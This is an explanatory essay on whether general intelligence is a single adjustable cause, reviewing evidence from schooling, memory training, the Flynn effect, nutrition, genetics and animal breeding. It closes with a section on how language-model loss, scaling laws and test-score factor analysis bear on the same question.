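Suppose solving a puzzle requires someone to stay focused, which they manage 60% of the time, and to picture a shape correctly, which they manage 90% of the time. If the two are independent, the person solves 54% of such puzzles. Perfect visualisation would raise this only to 60%, while raising their focus to 90% would raise it to 81%. Better focus would also help with many puzzles that involve no shapes. The theory therefore implies that a few processes are most worth improving, but that the benefit will be largest for people who are weak in them and will shrink as something else becomes the bottleneck.

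*Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* reports an experiment that supports part of this. People solved reasoning puzzles while doing a second task. Their scores fell if the second task occupied the part of working memory that controls attention, but not if it only filled their short-term storage for sounds or images. This is better evidence about causes than a correlation, because the researchers varied the second task. But they made attention temporarily worse and measured one kind of reasoning, so it doesn't follow that a lasting improvement in attention would raise scores on most tests.

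### Abilities that help one another grow

A good memory helps a child learn new words, and knowing more words makes stories easier to remember. In 2006, van der Maas and colleagues proposed that abilities helping each other develop in this way, which they called mutualism, could produce *g* by itself. They borrowed the mathematics from ecology, where it describes species that benefit from one another's presence.

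In their model, each ability *xᵢ* grows at the rate

*aᵢxᵢ*(1 − *xᵢ*/*Kᵢ*) + *aᵢ* Σ *Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ*/*Kᵢ*.

The first part describes growth that is quick to begin with and levels off at a limit, *Kᵢ*, which reflects things like the size of the relevant brain area. The second part adds the help that the ability gets from all the others, where *Mᵢⱼ* is how much ability *j* helps ability *i*. When growth stops, each ability has reached

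*xᵢ* = *Kᵢ* + Σ *Mᵢⱼxⱼ*,

which is its own limit plus the help it receives.

They simulated 1,000 people with sixteen abilities each. Every ability had a limit of about 3, and every *Mᵢⱼ* was 0.05. Each of the other fifteen abilities adds 0.05*x* to an average ability, which settles where *x* = 3 + 0.75*x*, so *x* = 12 and most of a person's final ability came from mutual help. The limits were independent, yet the final abilities correlated at about 0.5, and a single factor fitted them well. They then ran a second simulation without mutual help, in which a common cause made the limits correlate at 0.5. The two sets of scores looked practically the same.

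In the mutualism simulation, two people could have the same *g* for different reasons. One might have an unusually high limit for memory and the other for language, and in each case the advantage would have raised all the person's other abilities.

In the model, the final levels of the abilities depend on their limits and not on where they start, so a course that temporarily raises a child's vocabulary without changing any limit will have no lasting effect. The ability with the highest loading on *g* is also not necessarily the best one to improve. Van der Maas and colleagues ran one simulation in which the sixteenth ability strongly helped all the others and another in which the others strongly helped it, and it had the highest loading in both.

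Mutualism explains the effects of brain damage better than Thomson's model does. Short-term memory may be essential for learning a skill but unnecessary afterwards, so the two can correlate in the population even though an injured person can lose short-term memory and keep the skill.

The model's account of childhood is less decisive than it looks. Test results from the first three years of life barely predict scores at 18, while results from later childhood predict them well. The model reproduces this pattern, but so did the simulation with a common cause, because the same growth curve produces it in both.

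Following people over time offers a more direct test. In *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning* (2017), Kievit, Lindenberger and colleagues tested 785 people aged 14 to 25 twice. Those who began with larger vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and those who began with better reasoning gained more in vocabulary. Mutualism predicts this, and a model with only a general factor fitted the results less well. But the study was observational, so something else, such as a better school, could have improved both abilities.

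### Differences between people and processes within a person

Good typists are usually both faster and more accurate than beginners, so speed and accuracy are positively correlated across a group of typists. But if one typist speeds up, she will make more mistakes, so the effect within each person has the opposite sign from the correlation between people.

In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (2003), Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden argue that a factor describing differences between people need not correspond to any process inside a person. *Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS* notes that the theory of general intelligence nevertheless treats *g* as an ability each person has and uses on many tasks. This further claim may be true, but tests given once to many people cannot establish it.

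Conversely, a brain could have an adjustable parameter that affects every mental ability but has nothing to do with *g*, because it is set at about the same level in everyone. For example, every mental ability depends on oxygen, and someone who is short of it will think badly about everything. But healthy people at sea level all have plenty, so differences in oxygen contribute almost nothing to the correlations between their test scores, and factor analysis would miss its effect.

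### One correlation, four different results

Each of the three main explanations can account for a correlation of 0.5 between two tests, A and B. Suppose someone finds a way to raise people's scores on test A by 10 points. The table shows how much their scores on test B would rise under each explanation, using the numbers from the examples above and treating each of the sixteen abilities in the mutualism model as a test.

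| Explanation | What someone improves | Average gain on test B |
|---|---|---|
| Common cause, equal loadings | The common cause | 10 |
| Common cause, equal loadings | A skill used only in test A | 0 |
| Sampling | A few of the abilities used in test A, picked at random | 5 |
| Mutualism | The limit on ability A | 1.7 |

The figure for sampling is 5 because test B uses about half of the abilities in test A. The figure for mutualism comes from solving the equation for the final levels. If the limit on ability A rises by 1, ability A ends up 1.14 higher and each of the other fifteen 0.19 higher, one sixth as much.

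A single experiment could still mislead. Better nutrition might improve all 1,000 abilities in the sampling model, or raise all sixteen limits in the mutualism model. Test B would then gain the full 10 points without any common cause inside the mind. Coaching that raised only test A would fit the second row, so it would not refute a common cause either. Researchers would have to try several changes and compare how far the gains spread. The correlation is 0.5 in every row, so no one could tell from it alone whether a gain of 10 points on one test would bring 10 points on the other or none.

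## Attempts to raise or lower intelligence in people and animals

A year of school raises people's scores on intelligence tests, and childhood lead exposure seems to lower them. Neither fact shows that intelligence is an adjustable parameter, because an IQ score can change while *g* stays the same.

An IQ score combines the results of several tests on a scale with an average of 100 and a standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely people's scores spread, of 15. If *g* is a common cause of scores on the three invented tests, which have loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, then raising everyone's *g* by 10 points would raise those scores by 9, 8 and 6 points, an average of about 7.7. A teacher who drilled pupils on the last test alone until they gained 23 points on it would produce the same average gain without changing *g*.

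The two cases can be told apart only by comparing results on individual tests. A change that works through *g* should raise scores most on the tests with the highest *g* loadings. If that pattern is missing, the change probably worked in some other way, though finding the pattern would not prove that *g* is a common cause.

### An extra year of school

People who stay in education longer tend to have had higher intelligence test scores to begin with, so comparing graduates with early leavers would exaggerate the effect of education on those scores. *How much does education improve intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) combined 142 estimates from studies that each dealt with this problem in one of three ways.

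| Comparison | People | IQ points per extra year |
|---|---|---|
| People with similar earlier scores but different amounts of education | 51,645 | 1.2 |
| People before and after a change in the law on schooling | 456,963 | 2.1 |
| Children born on either side of the cutoff date for starting school | 107,204 | 5.2 |

Changes in schooling laws make good natural experiments because pupils don't choose when a reform reaches them. Norway, for example, raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine between 1955 and 1972, at different times in different areas. Judging by men's scores on intelligence tests at military service, each extra year of schooling added 3.7 IQ points.

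The cutoff date is also rather like a lottery, since two children born a day apart can start school a year apart. But 38 of the 86 estimates based on it come from tests of subjects that schools teach directly, such as reading and arithmetic. Children gained 6.2 points a year on those tests and 3.8 on the others. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found no study that followed these children into adulthood.

Even the lowest figure may be too high. Suppose two 12-year-olds both score 110, but one was having a bad day. That child is more likely to go to university and to score higher next time, even if university has no effect on intelligence. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability* makes this criticism and finds that higher education has a smaller effect after allowing for unreliable tests.

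Recent work on reforms agrees with the older studies. Cappellari, Checchi and Ovidi (2026), in *Schooling and adult cognitive skills*, used reforms in 21 European countries and found that an extra year of schooling raised adults' literacy and numeracy by 0.2 to 0.25 SD. That would be 3 to 4 points on an IQ scale, but schools teach reading and arithmetic, so the result is weak evidence about whether schooling raises *g*.

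### Whether schooling raises *g*

Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found gains on both main types of intelligence test. "Fluid" tests, such as reasoning puzzles, require little outside knowledge, while "crystallised" tests measure acquired knowledge, such as vocabulary. In the studies of cutoff dates, an extra year of school added 5.1 points on fluid tests and 5.4 on crystallised ones. This broad improvement could come from many separate lessons. Most of the studies looked at individual tests, so Ritchie and Tucker-Drob could not say whether *g* had risen.

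Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015), in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, tackled that question directly. They studied 1,091 people born in 1936, most of whom had taken an intelligence test in Scotland at age 11. At about 70, these people took ten different tests. The researchers then compared three accounts of how schooling had affected the later scores, allowing for the childhood score in each:

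- Schooling raised *g*, and *g* raised all ten scores.
- Schooling raised *g* and also improved a few tests directly.
- Schooling improved particular tests and did not affect *g*.

The last account fitted best. In it, schooling directly affected scores on seven of the tests, most strongly the one on remembering stories. Schooling made no clear difference to the other three, which rely heavily on working memory. They involved repeating digits backwards, reordering mixed letters and numbers, and remembering a sequence of locations.

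This is the best evidence here that schooling raises scores on particular tests rather than *g*, but it is not conclusive. When the researchers adjusted each of the ten scores separately for childhood IQ, the model in which schooling affects only particular tests was only marginally better than the one in which it also affects *g*. They had just one childhood test, so they could not measure how much each person's *g* had changed. It is also possible that schooling raised *g* at age 20 and that the effect had worn off by 70.

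Another study of older people, *Contribution of IQ in young adulthood*, found that those with more education had higher *g* after allowing for their earlier IQ. Education accounted for 3.6% of the variance. This is compatible with the results of Ritchie and colleagues, who found a similar link, of about 2%, when they assumed that schooling affected scores only through *g*. They left this link out of their best model because direct effects on separate tests explained the scores better.

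Schooling may also strengthen some fairly general processes. *School changes minds*, a meta-analysis of studies that use school-entry cutoff dates, reports a modest improvement in children's executive functions, such as resisting an impulse and sustaining attention. According to process overlap theory, these functions are the bottlenecks in many kinds of thinking, so even a small gain could help with many tasks.

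People with higher IQs tend to do better at work and live longer, but Ritchie and Tucker-Drob knew of no study that had tested whether IQ points gained through schooling bring those benefits. One study found that raising the school leaving age improved both IQ and health. But schooling could have improved health in ways other than raising IQ, such as leading to safer jobs.

### Training working memory

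If working memory limits many kinds of thinking, training it might raise general intelligence. Susanne Jaeggi and colleagues tested this in *Improving Fluid Intelligence with Training on Working Memory* (2008), with about 70 young adults. Those who trained watched a square move around a grid while they listened to a series of letters. They had to notice when the position or the letter matched the one a certain number of steps earlier. The program increased that number as they improved.

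Groups trained about 25 minutes a day for 8, 12, 17 or 19 days. According to *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity*, whether people had trained accounted for 17% of the variation in how many digits they could later remember and 7% of the variation in their scores on reasoning puzzles. The groups that trained for more days gained more on the puzzles.

The study had serious weaknesses. The comparison groups did no training, so the trained groups may have tried harder because they expected to improve. The group with the fewest days of training also took a different reasoning test from the others, which makes the apparent benefit of longer training hard to interpret.

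A later experiment, *Failure of Working Memory Training to Enhance Cognition or Intelligence*, improved the comparison by giving one group 20 sessions of similar memory training, another 20 sessions of tracking objects on a screen, and a third no training. Both trained groups got much better at what they had practised and kept the improvement for at least six months. Neither improved on any other test, including other tests of working memory.

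Meta-analyses show slightly more favourable results for closely related tasks. *Can we enhance working memory?* combines 52 comparisons covering 3,737 people and finds that training raised scores on unpractised tests of working memory by 0.18 standard deviations. *Examining Working Memory Training for Healthy Adults*, which combines six earlier meta-analyses, also reports a small gain. But *There is No Supporting Evidence for a Far Transfer* reviews a similar analysis by Giovanni Sala and colleagues and concludes that the training does not help with distant skills such as reasoning or language.

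The training hardly changed working memory, so the experiments can't rule it out as a common cause of other abilities. Even if a 1 SD rise in working memory raised reasoning by 0.6 SD, which would be a very large effect, a rise of 0.18 SD would add only about 0.11 SD to reasoning, or 1.6 IQ points. An experiment would need well over a thousand people in each group to detect that reliably. The failures show that this kind of practice is a poor way to raise general intelligence, but they are much weaker evidence about what a large increase in working memory would do.

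*Transfer Effects of Integrated Adaptive Working Memory Training in School-Age Children*, a recent experiment with 89 children aged about nine, suggests that some training helps with schoolwork. After six sessions, the trained children had improved at exact calculation but not at estimating. The researchers think the benefit depends on how much the trained task and the new task have in common. Each group had only about 30 children, so the result needs repeating.

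### Rising scores across generations

Average IQ scores rose in many countries during the twentieth century, typically by about three points a decade. Psychologists call this the Flynn effect, after James Flynn, who documented it. Genes could not have changed nearly fast enough to explain it. *Inequality, Education, Workforce Preparedness, and Complex Problem Solving* cites the rise as evidence that environments can change general cognitive ability.

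The rise even appears in tests of accumulated knowledge. *Pervasiveness of the IQ Rise* finds an average gain of 2.3 points a decade on a German vocabulary test, based on 960 samples from between 1971 and 2007. In *One Century of Global IQ Gains* (2015), Jakob Pietschnig and Martin Voracek combined results from almost four million people in 31 countries. Scores rose by about 4.1 points a decade on fluid tests, compared with 2.1 on crystallised tests and 2.8 on full IQ tests.

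Whether people became more intelligent depends partly on whether the tests still measured the same thing. Flynn gave the example of a question about what dogs and rabbits have in common. In 1900 a sensible answer might have been that people use dogs to hunt rabbits, but the answer that earns full marks is that both are mammals. Schools have since taught nearly everyone to classify things this way, so a modern child can score higher on such questions than an equally clever child from 1900.

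In *Are Intelligence Tests Measurement Invariant over Time?* (2004), Jelte Wicherts, Conor Dolan and colleagues looked for this kind of change. If a test measures the same ability in the same way in two generations, people with equal ability should score the same on average, whichever generation they belong to. The researchers made five comparisons of earlier and later test-takers from the Netherlands, Denmark and Estonia. One compared Dutch adults from the late 1960s with others from the late 1990s, and another compared Estonian schoolchildren from the 1930s and the 1990s.

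The requirement failed in all five. Increases in the underlying factors couldn't explain the whole pattern, because some tests had risen too much and others too little. The factors may still have risen somewhat, so this doesn't make the Flynn effect an illusion, but nobody can infer the size of any rise in *g* from the rise in IQ. Ritchie and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis in which scores rose most on the tests with lower loadings on *g*, the opposite of what a rise in *g* would produce.

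The Flynn effect and schooling seem to have raised scores on fluid and crystallised tests in different proportions. In Pietschnig and Voracek's figures for the Flynn effect, a 10-point rise on full IQ tests corresponds to about 15 points on fluid tests and 7.5 on crystallised ones. In the studies of school cutoff dates, the gains on the two types of test were almost equal. The comparison is rough because the people and tests were different. Still, a population's 10-point gain in IQ is not enough to determine how much better its members have become at unfamiliar puzzles. A rise in IQ is therefore an ambiguous manipulation, though less so than a rise in total cholesterol, because both types of ability improved in both cases.

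### Iodine, lead and lost sleep

The body needs iodine to make thyroid hormones, which the brain needs in order to develop. A severe shortage during pregnancy can cause lasting intellectual disability in the child, and many countries prevent this by adding a little iodine to table salt. Iodine may be the closest thing in human biology to the brain chemistry parameter that Hanson mentioned.

Two randomised experiments tested iodine in schoolchildren with less severe shortages. In 2006, Michael Zimmermann and colleagues reported giving either iodine or a placebo to 310 children in Albania. After 24 weeks, the children who received iodine did better on four of seven tests, including visual reasoning puzzles and naming objects quickly. In 2009, Gordon, Rose and colleagues reported a similar experiment with 184 mildly deficient children in New Zealand. Iodine improved scores on two of four tests,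 both of reasoning, and raised the combined score by about 0.19 standard deviations.

A single substance, iodine, therefore improved several abilities that nobody had taught the children. It did not clearly improve every ability tested, and scores for quickly finding matching symbols rose in the Albanian experiment but not in the New Zealand one. The tests were short, so they may have failed to detect some improvements. More importantly, iodine helps children who lack it. There is no reason to expect a well-nourished child to become more intelligent by taking more, and too much can damage the thyroid.

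Lead appears to lower children's intelligence. Bruce Lanphear and colleagues (2005) pooled data on 1,333 children from seven long-term studies. Children with 30 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood scored about 7 IQ points lower than otherwise similar children with 2.4, and more than half of that difference appeared between 2.4 and 10 micrograms. The researchers adjusted for several differences between families, but this was not an experiment, and families exposed to more lead may differ in other ways.

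Removing lead from the blood does not necessarily undo the damage. In 2001, Walter Rogan and colleagues reported on a trial of the drug succimer in 780 young children with high blood lead levels. The drug lowered those levels modestly, but the treated children did no better on later tests than children who received a placebo. The reduction may have been too small to help. Lead may also disrupt a stage of brain development that a child can't repeat.

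Sleep loss is easier to study because volunteers recover. Julian Lim and David Dinges (2010) combined the results of 70 articles on people who had gone without sleep for up to two days. Tired people had many more lapses of attention during simple, dull tasks, an effect of about 0.78 SD. Their accuracy at reasoning fell by only about 0.13 SD, which could be due to chance. People may be able to rouse themselves for an interesting puzzle. Even a condition that affects the whole body can therefore harm some mental abilities far more than others.

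### Why lowering is easier than raising

It is easier to impair nearly all of a person's abilities than to improve them. A general anaesthetic temporarily removes vocabulary, arithmetic and spatial reasoning within a minute, and no known drug improves all three nearly as much. Hanson gives the similar example of a heavily drugged person.

This asymmetry would exist even if there were no such quantity as general intelligence. Suppose that solving a problem takes ten mental steps and a person gets each step right 95% of the time. They will get all ten right about 60% of the time. Perfecting one step raises the success rate only to 63%, but disabling one lowers it to zero. If many kinds of problem require that step, disabling it makes all of them unsolvable. So when one kind of damage lowers many abilities, it shows that those abilities depend on something in common, but not that increasing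 it would raise them.

Genetic evidence fits this picture. Asharq Al-Awsat's *26 جيناً نادراً ترتبط بانخفاض القدرات المعرفية*, an Arabic newspaper article, describes a study of more than 455,000 people, published in October 2026. The researchers found 26 genes in which rare changes affected, or at least correlated with, scores on a test of verbal and numerical reasoning. In all 26, people with the rare changes scored lower. About 40% of participants in the database had not taken the test, so the researchers estimated many of the scores from other information. A single test also can't show whether the changes affected *g*.

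Rare genetic changes would tend to be harmful in any complicated organ, because most random changes to a working machine make it worse and natural selection keeps the worst ones rare. The same study found 550 common genetic differences associated with scores. One version of each is associated with higher scores, so people do vary upwards as well as downwards, but in hundreds of places in the genome and by a very small amount at each. These differences could affect hundreds of separate abilities or all influence one quantity.

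### Do genes act through a general factor?

One way to find out is to compare a gene's effects on different tests with the tests' loadings on *g*.

de la Fuente, Davies and colleagues (2021), in *A general dimension of genetic sharing across diverse cognitive traits*, made this comparison with seven tests from the UK Biobank, a large medical database. Between 11,263 and 331,679 people had taken each test. On average, a general genetic factor accounted for 58% of the genetic variation in scores. The share was 95% for a test of switching between numbers and letters, but only 9% for reaction time.

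The researchers then searched for individual regions of DNA and found 30 whose variants were associated with differences in the general factor, and 24 whose effects did not fit the proportions that the factor requires. Three regions were on both lists, and the researchers regard these as probable false positives for the general factor. The other 27 are the closest thing in human genetics to many different causes acting on the same quantity. But each has a tiny effect, so the researchers may have missed departures from the expected proportions.

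One of the 24 variants that don't fit *g* is in *APOE*, a gene that affects the risk of Alzheimer's disease. The variant was associated with differences in most of the tests roughly as expected from *g*, but not in verbal and numerical reasoning, which changes little with age in this database. The variant probably affects how people's minds age more than how intelligent they are to begin with.

The size of the general factor depends on which tests go into it. Procopio, Keser and colleagues (2025), in *The Genetic Specificity of Cognitive Tests After Controlling for General Cognitive Ability*, added five tests of reading and language to the same seven. The general factor now accounted for 47% of the genetic variation, and the remaining 53% was specific to individual tests. When the researchers removed the general factor, the average genetic correlation between tests fell from 0.45 to −0.07.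 The large specific share is more informative than this fall, because they had constructed the factor to absorb what the tests share.

Twin studies also find large genetic effects on specific abilities that are separate from general intelligence. *Specific cognitive abilities are highly heritable independent of general intelligence* (Petrova, 2026) describes a meta-analysis of 77 publications. Genetic differences accounted for 56% of the variation in specific abilities such as reading and processing speed, and for 53% after the researchers removed the influence of general intelligence. So many of the genes that affect people's scores could change one ability without changing all the others.

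The choice of tests can alter what a gene seems to do. In *Distinguishing specific from broad genetic associations between external correlates and common factors* (2025), de la Fuente, Londoño-Correa and Tucker-Drob examined which other traits share genes with *g* itself and which share them with particular tests. The genetic correlation between *g* and years of education fell from 0.44 to 0.29 when they allowed education to be linked separately to two reasoning tests. The genetic correlation between *g* and schizophrenia was −0.39, and the pattern across the tests was consistent with a link through *g* alone.

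According to *Genetic risk for schizophrenia and bipolar disorder is linked to specific types of intelligence* (Dolan, 2026), an August 2026 study found that a higher genetic risk of schizophrenia goes with poorer problem-solving but greater accumulated knowledge. The UK Biobank tests hardly measure accumulated knowledge, so a study that relied on them could easily miss an increase in it. A gene that appears to lower all cognitive abilities may therefore lower only the ones tested.

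None of these studies changed anybody's genes. Researchers who compare unrelated people can mistake the effects of family background for effects of DNA. Assortative mating, which Hanson mentioned, can also distort genetic correlations. Comparing siblings is fairer because each child receives one of a parent's two versions of a gene at random.

### Breeding cleverer rats and guppies

Researchers can control which animals mate. In the 1920s the psychologist Robert Tryon began breeding rats at the University of California according to how many wrong turns they took in a maze with 17 choices. He mated the best performers with one another and the worst with one another. By about the seventh generation, the error counts of the "maze-bright" and "maze-dull" rats barely overlapped.

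Lloyd Searle tried to find out what Tryon had changed. In *The Organization of Hereditary Maze-Brightness and Maze-Dullness* (1949), he compared descendants of the two groups on 30 measures, using several mazes and other apparatus. The bright rats did better in Tryon's maze but had no general advantage. The dull rats did equally well or better in some of the other tests, such as escaping from water.

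Much of the difference seemed to be emotional. The bright rats were keener on food, which was the reward in Tryon's maze, and the dull rats were more afraid of the apparatus. Searle found no evidence that the groups differed in learning capacity as such. If Tryon's maze had been the only test, it would have seemed that he had bred more intelligent rats.

An inherited advantage can also depend on where the animals live. In 1958, Roderick Cooper and John Zubek raised rats from two other strains, again bred for good or poor maze performance, in different kinds of cage. In ordinary cages, the bright rats made about 117 errors and the dull ones 164. In bare cages, both made about 170. In cages with ramps, tunnels and other objects, the bright rats made 111 and the dull ones 120. Compared with ordinary cages, the richer cages mainly helped the dull rats, and the bare cages mainly harmed the bright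 ones. The effects of breeding and surroundings did not simply add together, as they might have if both adjusted the same parameter.

Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues (2013) bred guppies for large or small brains relative to their bodies, rather than for performance on a particular test. After two generations, brain size differed by about 9%. When food was the reward, large-brained females were better than small-brained females at learning to tell two symbols from four, but males showed no such difference. In a later experiment, large-brained males were faster than small-brained males at learning their way through a maze to a female.

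Brain size is a more plausible adjustable parameter than performance in one maze, because nobody had selected the fish for counting or navigation. But these are only two tasks, and a bigger brain may contain many separate improvements. Among people, the genetic correlation between total brain volume and *g* in the UK Biobank is only about 0.2.

The large-brained guppies also had smaller guts, and their first broods were 19% smaller. This weakens one objection to the idea that the brain has a resource parameter, namely that evolution would already have increased it if that helped. A change can make an animal better at learning and still leave it with fewer descendants. Breeders, or people who can supply plenty of food, need not accept the same trade-off.

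### Testing the three explanations of *g*

Most of these results are consistent with the common-cause explanation, but mainly because few of them test it. Memory training and lessons in classifying animals can raise scores without changing a common cause. Iodine and the 27 regions of DNA fit the explanation better, since each seems to affect several abilities that nobody trained. However, iodine or a gene might instead improve many separate parts of the brain. The explanation's clearest prediction is that a treatment could raise healthy people's scores on a wide range of tests in proportion to the tests' loadings, but no such treatment is known yet.

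Sampling explains why transfer depends on how similar two tasks are, as in the experiment with nine-year-olds. But the simple version in Thomson's model predicts too much transfer. If practising a memory task improves some of the small abilities it uses, adults should also get better at other tasks that use those abilities. In the experiment with 20 sessions, adults improved a lot at the practised task but not measurably at others, probably because they had learned tricks that worked only for that task. All three explanations have to allow for such tricks.

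Mutualism predicts that improvements spread weakly and fade unless something raises the limits on growth. Gains from preschool programmes often do fade. The gains from longer compulsory schooling seem to last, since Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found no decline with age in studies of changes to schooling laws. They suggest that education leads people into more demanding work, which keeps their abilities in use. Cappellari and colleagues found some support for this, because people with more schooling used reading and arithmetic more at work and had more chances to learn there.

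Influence in both directions is central to mutualism, and there is some evidence of it between education and intelligence. *Education, intelligence and Alzheimer's disease* uses genetic differences to estimate how much each affects the other. It finds that an extra year of schooling raises intelligence by about 0.16 SD, or 2.4 IQ points, and that higher intelligence also leads to more schooling. The method can give wrong estimates if the same genes directly affect both education and intelligence, which seems likely here.

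The University of Bristol's *Links between genetics and cognition change across childhood* reports that the effects of common genetic differences on test scores become easier to see later in childhood, while those of rare ones weaken. Mutualism could explain the growing effects, because a small early advantage in one ability would have time to help the others. A common cause that develops slowly could also explain them. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to raise one ability in young children by a large amount, leave the other abilities alone, and test all the abilities for years afterwards.

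## What happens when AI systems are made larger or given more time

AI developers can isolate the effects of size and time more easily than psychologists can isolate influences on children. Children differ in many ways at once, including their parents, schools and genes, so psychologists rely on twins, school reforms and birthdays near a cutoff date to separate one influence from another. AI developers can build two language models (programs that learn to predict text) from the same design and the same documents, make one ten times larger, and give both the same tests. They can also run a finished model twice on the same question, starting afresh each time, and change only how long it is allowed to work.

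Such experiments are expensive, so researchers run most of them on small models. To study the largest models, they usually have to compare ones released by different companies. Those models differ in size, data, age and purpose all at once, so it is hard to tell which difference caused a gap in performance.

### How prediction improves with size and data

A language model contains millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, it reads text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. An algorithm then adjusts the parameters to make the token that actually came next a little more probable.

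The loss, *L*, measures how badly the model predicts. It is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the right token. A loss of 2.53 means the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 8%, and a loss of 2.33 means about 10%.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls smoothly as developers increase the number of parameters, the amount of text or the computation used in training. Some of these trends held over a range of more than ten million to one. Whether the network was wide or deep hardly mattered. Two years later, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and fitted a formula to the results:

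*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵃ + *B*/*D*ᵇ.

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens in the training text. *E* is the loss that would remain even for an infinitely large model trained on unlimited text, because the next word can't always be predicted. *A*/*N*ᵃ is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and *B*/*D*ᵇ is the extra loss from the limited amount of training text. The exponents *a* and *b* determine how quickly these two terms shrink as *N* and *D* grow.

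*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) gives fitted values of about 1.82 for *E*, 478 for *A*, 2,144 for *B*, 0.347 for *a* and 0.367 for *b*. With these numbers, the formula predicts the following losses.

| Parameters | Tokens | Error from size | Error from data | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 0.36 | 0.35 | 2.53 |
| 10 billion | 20 billion | 0.16 | 0.35 | 2.33 |
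| 1 billion | 200 billion | 0.36 | 0.15 | 2.33 |

A developer can get the same improvement by making the model ten times larger or by training it on ten times more text. The two changes require about the same amount of computation, because training takes roughly 6 × *N* × *D* arithmetic operations, where *N* is the number of parameters in the model and *D* is the number of tokens it is trained on.

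Kaplan and Hoffmann disagreed about how to divide computation between model size and training text. Kaplan's group recommended very large models and relatively little text. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), they had extrapolated from the early stages of training, which biased them towards size. Hoffmann's group concluded that size and text should grow together, at about 20 tokens per parameter. They tested this by training a model, Chinchilla, with the same amount of computation as an earlier model, Gopher. Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters and four times the text, and it beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks.

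Training on 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a given training budget, but developers now often use far more, because a small model with a lot of training is cheaper to run afterwards.

The formula is still widely used. *Ambiguous Fits* (October 2026), a study of how researchers estimate such laws, takes it as its main case. But the formula is an approximation. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) reconstructed part of Hoffmann's data and disputed how precisely his group had estimated the constants. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* found that more flexible statistical methods predict the loss better than the formula.

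Because the formula adds the two terms, it wrongly implies that enlarging a model lowers the loss by the same amount however much text the model has read. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that increasing size and text together lowers the loss by more than the formula predicts. The formula is accurate in the middle of the range but wrong by several percent for a large model trained on little text or a small model trained on a great deal. Raising the sum of the two terms to a fitted power corrects most of the error. On their own data, the average error fell from 5.2% to 0.7% when they predicted the loss of models well outside the range used for fitting.

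### Two ways to reach the same loss

Loss is an average over every kind of text, including recipes, court judgments and computer code, so it might be only a summary index. One way to test this is to compare the two models in the table with a loss of 2.33. If loss is an adjustable parameter, they should have roughly the same abilities, even though one is larger and the other was trained on more text.

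Making a language model larger and training it on more text act, to a surprising extent, through one quantity: the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) cites several studies in which models of different sizes, trained on different amounts of text, did about equally well on tasks once they had reached the same loss. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes a broader result from Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2025), who found that loss corresponded to ability even when they changed the network's design or the way it divided text into tokens, as long as the training text stayed the same. No result from human psychology comes this close to showing that different changes act through one quantity.

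Two models with the same overall loss can still differ in particular skills. The larger one will probably answer more factual questions correctly, and the one trained on more text will probably write better code. Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025), in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, trained models of between 40 million and 8 billion parameters at nine levels of computation, and tested them on factual questions and programming. For the same amount of computation, using a larger model helped more with factual questions, while training on more text helped more with programming. Roberts and colleagues suggest that facts take up more parameters because they are harder to compress than code. The difference remained when they allowed for how much of the training text was relevant to each skill.

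Changing the training text has a larger effect. When Roberts and colleagues increased the share of code from about 11% to more than 80%, without using more computation, the models predicted code much better. At the higher shares, they predicted code better than models trained on the usual mixture with the next larger computing budget. The added code replaces text about other subjects.

When models are trained on different text, what a lower loss means depends on the text used to measure it. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of text, using a test of answering questions in conversation. For a given loss, one collection seemed to produce better models when the researchers measured loss on web pages, but the other did when they measured it on computer code. This is the problem of task weighting again, since the choice of text for measuring loss determines which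 abilities count.

Loss therefore behaves much like temperature when only the model's size, its design and the amount of text change, but more like an index when the text's subject matter changes.

### Tasks that gain little or get worse

Performance does not improve on every task as loss falls. Lourie and colleagues re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them (39%). On the others, it stayed flat, fluctuated, rose and then fell, improved suddenly after a long delay, or got steadily worse.

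In 2023, Ian McKenzie and colleagues collected tasks on which larger models did worse. In one, the model had to end a well-known saying with an unusual word. Larger models were more likely to give the usual ending, because they had learned it better. On some of these tasks, performance improved again in even larger models.

The 39% figure is the share of tasks on which researchers could have predicted the improvement from a simple curve, not the share that improved. Results also depend on the details of the test. On one set of common-sense questions, scores rose and fell in one study but improved steadily in another, which presented the questions differently and used different models. In another case, researchers saw no trend only because the models were too similar.

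Sudden improvements may also be more predictable than they look. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) used results from many models instead of a few sizes of one model. They found that several abilities that had seemed to appear abruptly followed a smooth S-shaped curve. They also predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent from the results of weaker models.

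A parameter can have sudden, weak or bad effects. Temperature is a parameter, yet heating a pan of water from 20°C to 30°C changes little, while heating it from 95°C to 105°C boils it away, and a warm kitchen softens butter but spoils milk. So if changes in a model's loss have unequal effects, that doesn't by itself show that loss is only an index.

### One factor in the scores of many models

Factor analysis works on AI models' test scores as it does on people's. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) collected the results of 591 models on 12 tests, including arithmetic problems, medical knowledge and reading comprehension. All the correlations between tests were positive, averaging 0.73, compared with about 0.45 to 0.50 for people. A general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance.

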